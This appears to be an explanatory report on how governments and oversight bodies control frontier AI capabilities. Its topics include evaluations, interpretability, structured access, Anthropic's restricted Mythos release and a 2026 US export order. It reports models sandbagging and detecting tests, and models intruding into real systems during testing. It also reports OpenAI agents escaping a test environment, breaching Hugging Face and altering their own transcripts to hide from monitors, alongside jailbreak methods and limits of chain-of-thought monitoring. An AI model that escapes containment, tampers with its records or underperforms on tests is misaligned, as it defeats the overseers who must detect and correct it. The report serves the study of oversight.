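# How governments and oversight bodies keep control of AI capabilities that their developers do not fully understand

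## What it means to control a capability nobody fully understands

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that can do many kinds of work, from writing software and answering scientific questions to carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable ones, called frontier models. A capability is anything such a model can do, including things its developer did not intend or has not yet discovered. The capabilities that most worry governments are helping with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. Public bodies now want a say in which models companies build, who may use them and where the copies go, but the companies themselves cannot fully explain the models they have built.

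### Abilities that nobody wrote

A general-purpose model gains its abilities through training, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer writes line by line. The model's developer writes the training procedure and chooses the data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the process. A model starts as a network of simple calculating units in layers, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength called a weight. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network. When the network gets an example wrong, such as by guessing the wrong next word, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds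 of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, people or automatic checkers score the model's answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour the kind of answer that scores well.

When training ends, the developer has a file of billions or trillions of numbers. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, but nobody can determine its abilities by examining the file.

The process also uses a lot of compute, the computing power needed to train or run a model. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Few organisations can afford that, which is one reason governments look to compute as a way to control AI development.

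A model's training target does not specify most of what the model learns to do. A network that learns to predict the next word in virology papers picks up some virology, including parts that a malicious user could exploit. Developers therefore find out what a model can do by testing it. They often use these tests, called capability evaluations, to find out whether the model can do something dangerous. A test may be a fixed set of questions, a simulated computer network to break into, or an exercise in which a "red team" of people plays the attacker and adapts its attempts to the particular model. The results are often inconclusive. In 2025 several companies released models with extra protections because their tests had neither shown nor ruled out that the models could help novices make biological weapons.

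Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with forbidden tasks. Developers train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. Most of these measures block access to a capability without removing it from the model's weights, so a user who gets around them (a "jailbreak") can still use it. Bengio and colleagues cite a crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers can also try to keep a capability out of the model altogether by filtering dangerous material from the training data, which seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. "Unlearning", a later round of training that suppresses an ability, has so far proved fragile.

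### Three kinds of understanding

Understanding a model can mean knowing that it can do something, predicting when it will do it, or explaining how it does it.

Overseers have made the most progress in learning whether a model can do something, but they can trust a test that finds a dangerous capability much more than one that finds none. A model that breaks into a test network can break into others like it. But if a model fails, the testers may have prompted it badly or given it too few tools. In some experiments, models have also performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that models distinguished tests from real use more often than a year before, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release.

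Prediction is even less reliable. Developers cannot always say which behaviours a training run will produce, and good test scores do not reliably carry over to real use. In one study from the same review, researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Another group got past safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense. Knowing about a tendency is also not enough to predict when it will appear. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes intrusions by the company's models into real computer systems during tests partly to two tendencies the company had already documented.

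Interpretability is the research field that tries to explain how AI models work. The researchers behind Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a site for this work, wrote of large language models in late 2025 that "nobody really knows how they work internally". As a model runs, each layer passes on long lists of numbers, called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, re-expresses the activations as "features", many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as distress or awareness of a test. One obstacle is volume. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) pointed out in *Circuits Updates* that even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or other things irrelevant to safety. They averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation,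 which gave far fewer features and usually a better overall description of the turn, but lost some detail.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use a model to translate its own activations into text. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The researchers train the two together until the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the text has to carry information about it. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally registered that it was being evaluated but did not say so. The training rewards text that helps the second copy and does not directly reward accuracy, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.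 Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents midway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, built a version that more reliably detects the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they presented it as the kind of result researchers might share at a lab meeting.

These tools find particular things in particular models, but none fully explains how a model works. Two leading teams have moved away from seeking such an explanation. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break networks into components and describe how the components produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported in December that over the past year the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour as it happens and finding its causes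 afterwards. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, had described much the same shift a year earlier.

Other researchers are more hopeful. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that a network's individual neurons are predictable and easy to describe briefly, though most of the field had thought them too tangled to study directly. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire, the start-up where these researchers work, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in this contested research.

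Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has lately put much work into finding the causes of real incidents, including its models' intrusions during tests. Outside investigators cannot always look inside the model. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written and could not query the model. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post about the inquiry, Henry (2026) reports that the word "interpretability" does not appear in the 91 pages that one of the investigating groups published.

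A public body can use the three kinds of understanding for different purposes. If it knows that a model can break into a power company's network, it has enough reason to restrict the model. If it could predict when the model would try, and for whom, it could permit most uses and forbid a few. It needs an explanation to tell whether a developer's repair removed the cause of a fault or only the symptom that the test detects.

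### Decision authority, and how a body loses it

Decision authority is the right to permit, restrict or stop something, together with the information to decide well and the means to enforce the decision. A body that has only two of these can still fail.

A regulator that can block releases and impose fines heavy enough to make companies obey will still approve a dangerous model if it relies on the developer's own tests and those tests missed the danger. Developers know much more than regulators about the data they used, the safety problems that arose and how the model did on internal tests, because they disclose only part of this information. They also have internal systems more capable than any that outsiders can examine.

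A government testing institute may find that a model gives real help with a weapon, and the state behind it has courts and police. But if the developer submitted the model voluntarily and no law ties release to the test result, the institute can only advise. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that this weakness was general, with most risk management still voluntary and no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk was acceptable.

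Governments most often lack the means of enforcement when a developer operates from another country. A country may have a sound law against a service and good evidence for applying it, but the developer's servers, staff and money are abroad.

A body that once had authority over a capability can lose it in two ways. It may no longer know what it is deciding about, because the tests no longer reflect what the model does in use or because the company now has a newer model that outsiders have not seen. Or the capability may have spread beyond the organisation that the body can command. This can happen when a developer publishes the model's weights, which nobody can then recall, or when thieves copy them. A competitor can also gain much of the ability without the weights through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues cite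 researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from the best existing models.

Not knowing what a model can do and losing control of its weights are problems with largely different remedies. Oversight bodies need better tests to find out what a model can do, even if its weights are perfectly secured, and those tests can't recover weights that have already been copied. A body can also face both problems at once, since it may discover what a model can do only after copies have spread.

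### Where a body can act, and with what

A public body can intervene before a developer trains a model, before the developer uses it inside the company, before it is released, and after release.

| Point of action | What the body can know | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The planned compute and data, and how earlier models turned out | Everything, since no model exists yet |
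| Before internal use | The results of the first tests | Nearly everything, if the company has kept the weights secure |
| Before release | Fuller tests, and experience from use inside the company | Public use, though not what the model has already done inside the company |
| After release | What users do with the model, and what goes wrong | Further use, where the developer runs the model on its own computers; very little, where the weights are public |

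Further down the table, overseers know more about a capability but have less room to reverse a decision. Rules based on training compute are meant to avoid this problem by treating a large training run as a sign of danger before there is a model to test. These rules become somewhat less effective as developers learn to improve a model's performance by using more compute when people use it.

At these points a government or oversight body has four levers. Licensing makes an activity unlawful until a public body permits it. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the regulator can grant a licence without requiring an explanation of how the capability works, just as regulators approve medicines whose mechanism nobody knows. Such a licence is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Access control lets chosen users run a model on the developer's computers, under conditions, without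 giving them the weights. It is the easiest lever to reverse, because the developer can see how the model is used and cut off access. However, the developer keeps control of that access unless the law gives the state some power over it.

A state that owns all or enough of an AI company can appoint its managers and ask for internal test results without passing a new law, but the company's scientists will understand the model no better than before. The remaining option is to control who gets the chips to train and run models, or who gets the models themselves. Officials can count chips more easily than they can measure a model's abilities, so they can ration chips while knowing little about any particular model. But rationing chips is imprecise because the same chips can be used for harmless and dangerous work.

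### Detection and reversal as a substitute for understanding

Governments and oversight bodies can use any of their tools for controlling AI without a complete explanation of how models work, and on present evidence a body that insisted on one would wait a long time. It is not yet clear whether control requires that understanding, or only that somebody detects problems and has the power to reverse the decisions that led to them.

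The July breach offers some support for the more modest requirement. OpenAI has a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out as it works, but it was not running at the time. Henry quotes the company as saying that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. If that is right, stopping the model required someone to watch it and be able to shut it down, but did not require anyone to explain it.

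Yet the same agents had researched how to spoof, edit or delete their own transcripts. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and took part in the inquiry, found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out having missed better ones. Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, monitors will have to read activations, and detection will depend on the unfinished science of explaining them.

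Reversal also has limits, since a company can shut down a model on its own servers but cannot undo a break-in or recover a copied file. A body that relies on detection and reversal assumes that it will notice a dangerous capability in time, and that someone under its authority will still be able to switch the model off. Governments and companies repeatedly made similar assumptions in 2025 and 2026. The results depended on who made each decision, on what evidence and under what authority, and on whether anyone could enforce or reverse it.

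## The restricted release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model, and said it did not plan to release it to the public. Its staff had found that the model could discover and exploit software security flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic instead gave a chosen group access for defensive use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the scheme, names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and set a price for use beyond that. It had been talking to US officials about the model, but it made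 the decision to restrict access itself, based on its own tests.

### What the tests found

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code that uses it. Anthropic's earlier models could find vulnerabilities but rarely wrote working exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6 on vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser that its developers had already patched. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The researchers also ran both models on roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each could cause, from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of what the program does next). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview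 reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

They then looked for previously unknown flaws. They put a program and its source code in a sealed-off computing environment, asked the model in a single paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. The model read the code, guessed where it might fail, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration attack. Another copy of the model judged whether the finding was real and important.

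The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD keeps a list of the stretches of data that the computer at the other end has not yet acknowledged. Its code checked where an acknowledged stretch ended but not where it began. An attacker could crash the machine by sending a starting point far out of range, which made the system delete the only item on the list and then try to attach a new item to the deleted one. The thousand runs that found this flaw and several dozen others cost under $20,000. Even Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask the model to find a way to run code on someone else's machine and have a complete exploit the next morning.

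Outsiders could check little of this at first. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched in April, so Carlini and colleagues could not describe them without helping attackers. They published cryptographic hashes of some withheld reports, a kind of fingerprint that lets anyone confirm later that the reports existed when the hashes were published. They also hired security contractors, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

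In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, independently judged the model a step up over its predecessors. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* gives the institute's figures. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also took over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that no model had completed before. The network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the institute left open whether the model could do the same to a well-guarded company.

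Carlini and colleagues report that they did not explicitly train Claude Mythos for its hacking abilities, which emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. AISI sees the same pattern across the industry, The Decoder reported when the institute tested a rival model. A government therefore could not have prevented the capability by forbidding companies to train models for cyberattacks. The same improvements make a model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say that Mythos's skill at combining several flaws into a complete attack was one of the main reasons for its restricted release.

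### How access control works

The theory behind this kind of release is four years older. Shevlane (2022) pointed out in *Structured Access* that an AI model is both information, a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that does practical work. A developer can let people use the tool for certain purposes without giving them the file. Publishing only part of the file cannot limit people to good uses, because the model does not run if too little is published, and anyone with enough of the file to run it can use it for any purpose.

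Shevlane divided the necessary controls into use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from removing those limits by retraining the model or building a copy. Both work best when the model stays on computers that the user does not control. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to approved users over the internet from 2020, partly for commercial reasons and partly for fear of mass-produced disinformation. Even so, Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called Project Glasswing a departure from how companies had previously released their frontier models.

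The procedure for Mythos has four steps. First, the weights stay on servers run by Anthropic or by cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and users send requests to those servers and receive answers.

Second, Anthropic vets the user. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company expanded in October 2026, an applicant proves its identity, describes its security work and confirms that it has certain protections of its own, such as multi-factor login. The programme has three tiers:

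| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | User limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days (target) |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks (target) |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | No target; done with the US government |

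Third, Anthropic keeps records of use for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. Some customers are exempt and can use the model with no data retained, which weakens this step for them. Fourth, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. It prohibits certain uses in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

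Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got into the model on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen. Anthropic did not confirm the story, but told reporters that it was investigating a claim of access through an outside contractor's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The group was reportedly not using the model for cybersecurity. If the account is right, the vetting failed at a supplier, which partners' applications do not cover. Anthropic could still shut the group out, because they were using the model on servers they did not control.

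### Who got in

Anthropic's first choices left out the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American agency with the most obvious claim to access, which helps to protect civilian systems from banks to power plants. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), CISA had no access two weeks after the launch, although Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do. By then, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing the model, as was the National Security Agency, even though the Department of Defense, which oversees the latter, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Axios could not establish why CISA lacked access. The agency had lost more than a third of its staff, and other officials, including the national cyber director at the White House, were negotiating on behalf of civilian agencies. CISA got full access only in June,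 and Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that the White House had still not told it how to use the model.

At the end of April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the opposition to security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied, in a statement in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that compute was not a constraint and that it was discussing new partners with the government. A month later it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, more than twice the number the White House had objected to. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions several weeks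 of close collaboration with the US government before this expansion. White House opposition may have delayed the expansion but did not prevent it.

European public bodies had less influence. Britain's AISI was able to test the model in April, but the first offer to an EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA, came only at the end of May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile opened talks with the European Commission about access to a comparable model. In *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, LaCasse interpreted OpenAI's offer as a competitor's attempt to present itself as the alternative.

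ENISA and Anthropic then had to agree on terms, including how much of the EU's systems the company could see when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The third step of access control is awkward here because a public agency that uses the model to look for its own weak points may reveal them to a foreign company. A US export ban in June then interrupted the talks. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation had not yet led to access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA began testing only in September. By then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which the agency did not get. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that AISI, which had tested the original model, did not get it either.

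### Fable for the public, Mythos by application

In April, Anthropic said it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to block their most dangerous uses. On 2 June, when it expanded the partnership, it wrote that it did not yet have such safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. On 9 June, it announced that it had them and launched a new model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for the Glasswing partners.

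Fable's main protection is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a dangerous request about cyberattacks, or almost any request about biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic acknowledged that it probably could not rule out such jailbreaks, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

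In April the company called the model's abilities too dangerous for general use. Nine weeks later it sold them to the public behind a filter. The evidence that the filter worked came mostly from the company and from testers it had engaged. A US order soon took both Fable and Mythos 5 offline. When the order ended, Fable came back for everyone, but Mythos 5 returned only to a set of American organisations, with the government's approval.

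The two tiers have lasted through two further versions. With version 5.1, in September, Anthropic let Fable users look for vulnerabilities but still not write exploits. Mythos 5.1 went only to US organisations at first, while the company coordinated with the government on admitting others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes the same arrangement, with Fable for all users and Mythos for organisations that apply and pass the checks. At the end of November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to US public-sector security teams through a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

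The line between the tiers now depends almost entirely on safeguards, which keep the public from using cyberattack abilities that the generally available model already has. In the test results that accompany Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's generally available Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a test of cyberattack scenarios with its safeguards switched off. Mythos 5.1, restricted to vetted users two months earlier, in September, had scored 61.7%.

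### Whether a company should hold the keys

The best argument for leaving the choice to the developer is speed. Anthropic learned what the model could do in the weeks before April and could restrict it at once because it had the weights. A legislature would have needed months to pass a rule, and a regulator would first have had to learn what Anthropic already knew. The software developer Simon Willison was among those who agreed with the company. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, he pointed to its argument that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026).

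But the choice of partners also gave some companies a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, had access from the first day, while their competitors had to request it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. It also noted that the restriction allowed Anthropic and OpenAI to earn money from dangerous capabilities while they considered going public. A company in that position has reasons to favour large customers and to widen access when it wants more revenue, and outsiders cannot tell whether those reasons influenced the decisions.

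Those left out had no right of appeal to a public body. In *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, Paul Timmers, a former European Commission official now at KU Leuven, warned that selective distribution creates a bottleneck for access to the model's power, which affects Europe's technological independence. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that members of the European Parliament discussed Europe's reliance on foreign AI companies when an Anthropic employee appeared before them on 14 July.

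Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers. He answered that publishing the model would not give the public collective control either, because each user could use it as they liked but could not control how others used it. Communal control requires someone who can set conditions, and access control at least provides a way to apply them. Governments or an independent body could then decide which capabilities should be available to whom. Anthropic has suggested that an independent organisation might be the right body for such work in the medium term.

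This is a better defence of the method than of the company's discretion. In an emergency, it makes sense for whoever holds the weights to restrict access first and consult later. But by the autumn the emergency measure had become a standing programme that took applications, and Anthropic still wrote the rules and decided most cases. The US government had joined the review of the most sensitive tier, but this gave no other government a say. Anthropic's superior knowledge was also a weaker reason for leaving the decisions to it by then, since AISI had shown within weeks that a public body can measure these abilities itself when a developer gives it access.

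### How long the head start lasted

For about three weeks, Mythos Preview was the only model known to have completed AISI's simulated network attack. On 30 April the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos, too small a difference to show which was better. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that anyone could use GPT-5.5 and added that a smaller, cheaper model had done as well with more help from the person prompting it.

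Anthropic kept some of its lead. In later tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for GPT-5.5, and was the first model to solve a second simulation. Anthropic offered the newer version under the same name, so a body that tests a model only at launch can underestimate the capabilities of the product a few weeks later.

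The restriction also continued to matter after a rival caught up, because OpenAI took a similar approach. It put guardrails on the public version of GPT-5.5 and kept a less guarded version for vetted security researchers. Attackers would get the full ability only if they broke the safeguards, or if some developer released or copied a comparable model without any. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards, which Anthropic's own access rules could not prevent.

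The value of the interval depended on how many flaws defenders could repair in it, because anyone else whose model can find a flaw can still exploit it until it is patched. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic reported that the slow part was now checking them, telling the people responsible and getting patches written and installed. Much of that work falls to the maintainers of open-source software. In August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help them, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

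## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline, and the release reviews around it

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 away from foreign nationals. Fable had been open to the public for three days. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers the same day, and they stayed off until Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, apart from a partial exemption for Mythos 5. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

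Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order that offered AI developers a voluntary review of their models and stated that it created no licensing requirement. The directive relied on different powers and made cooperation compulsory.

### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's main civilian tester of AI models. It gets models through agreements with their developers. The first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for publishing the results and included no other frontier developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and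 xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he rescinded an order by President Biden that required AI companies to share safety test results with the government.

The agreements gave CAISI information but no power to delay a release, and it was uncertain whether CAISI had the resources for a larger role. The June order relied on money that agencies already had, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations would do technical work such as building a benchmark, and with what resources. To find more specialists, the order expanded hiring through the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment scheme. By early June the scheme had hired ten people in about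 six months, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new order. The Gizmodo article also describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should be told.

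### What section 3 of the order provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Much of it concerns defending government networks, but section 3 deals with new frontier models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments and agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to do two things.

They had to develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests, for "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how well a model must do on it to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, makes this decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA and others. Read literally, this wording lets the director choose the threshold. Tech Policy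 Press, a site on technology and democracy, takes it to include the final decision on each model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stressed that the decision therefore rests with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition.
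2. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Conditions protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against leaks by insiders.
3. It can work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

News reports often described the 30 days as a wait before public release. In the text, the 30 days run up to when selected outsiders receive the model, so a public launch could come later.

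Under its final clause, Section 3 does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. It also gives no one the power to stop a release when the tests go badly. The section covers only cyberattack abilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

Developers can decline the review, but they cannot decline the designation. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objects that the NSA makes that decision "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model did. The designation carries no penalty under the order, but it identifies the models that officials consider dangerous.

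The benchmark has a technical problem too. Nguyen objects in *The AI Security Executive Order Is Finally Here* that frontier models have no fixed ceiling on their capabilities. A model that looks unremarkable in isolated tests could become a potent hacking tool inside an automated system with access to real networks. Its designation would then depend partly on the tools its testers gave it.

The clause against licensing limits only what section 3 authorises, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws. Commerce soon used one of those powers to impose a licence requirement.

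### How a nationality rule became a general shutdown

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, and Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic then needed a licence for any export or transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter is public only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

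CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. The shutdown followed from how US export law treats people inside the country. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law counts this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore could not comply by blocking connections from abroad. It needed to know which of its US users were neither citizens nor lawful residents, and it said it could not separate them from other users at short notice.

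Many requests did not come from a logged-in person. Greenberg Traurig warned clients that any of their sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents that used Anthropic's models might pass on a request from a foreign employee. Anthropic kept its other models running, including Claude Opus 4.8, and some customers could switch to those.

The directive thus had a much wider effect than its wording suggested. Americans, whom it did not mention, also lost access. It is unclear whether Commerce expected this, but it was foreseeable for a service that, by Anthropic's account, reached hundreds of millions of people.

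### The disputed flaw

The letter gave no specific reason. Mayer Brown summarises press reports that an American company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The method reportedly gave access to the model's full cyberattack abilities, including finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working exploits.

Anthropic disputed this the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one possible jailbreak, which it considered narrow. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without any bypass. Anthropic repeated its launch warning that no safeguards were perfect, and argued that if one such finding justified a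 recall, no frontier developer could release a new model.

Anthropic's best point is the comparison with GPT-5.5, which no known order restricted. If an attacker could get the same help from that rival model, taking Fable offline did little to protect anyone. But the demonstration showed only the minimum that the bypass could do. One trial revealed minor flaws, but given the underlying model's abilities, a more skilled user might have found serious ones with the same method. Anthropic also had a large commercial interest in playing down the finding.

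A regulator could have settled much of this by running the bypass on difficult targets and comparing the results with those of other models. Commerce may have had such results, but it published none, so outsiders had only the company's account.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Commerce cited two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows it to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows it to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

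The second power fits the directive badly. It concerns particular countries and military users, while the letter covered every foreign person, including civilians in countries such as Canada and France. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter never identified the military-intelligence uses it was meant to prevent. Mayer Brown thought public reports of the models' attack abilities gave the government some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide restriction on those grounds.

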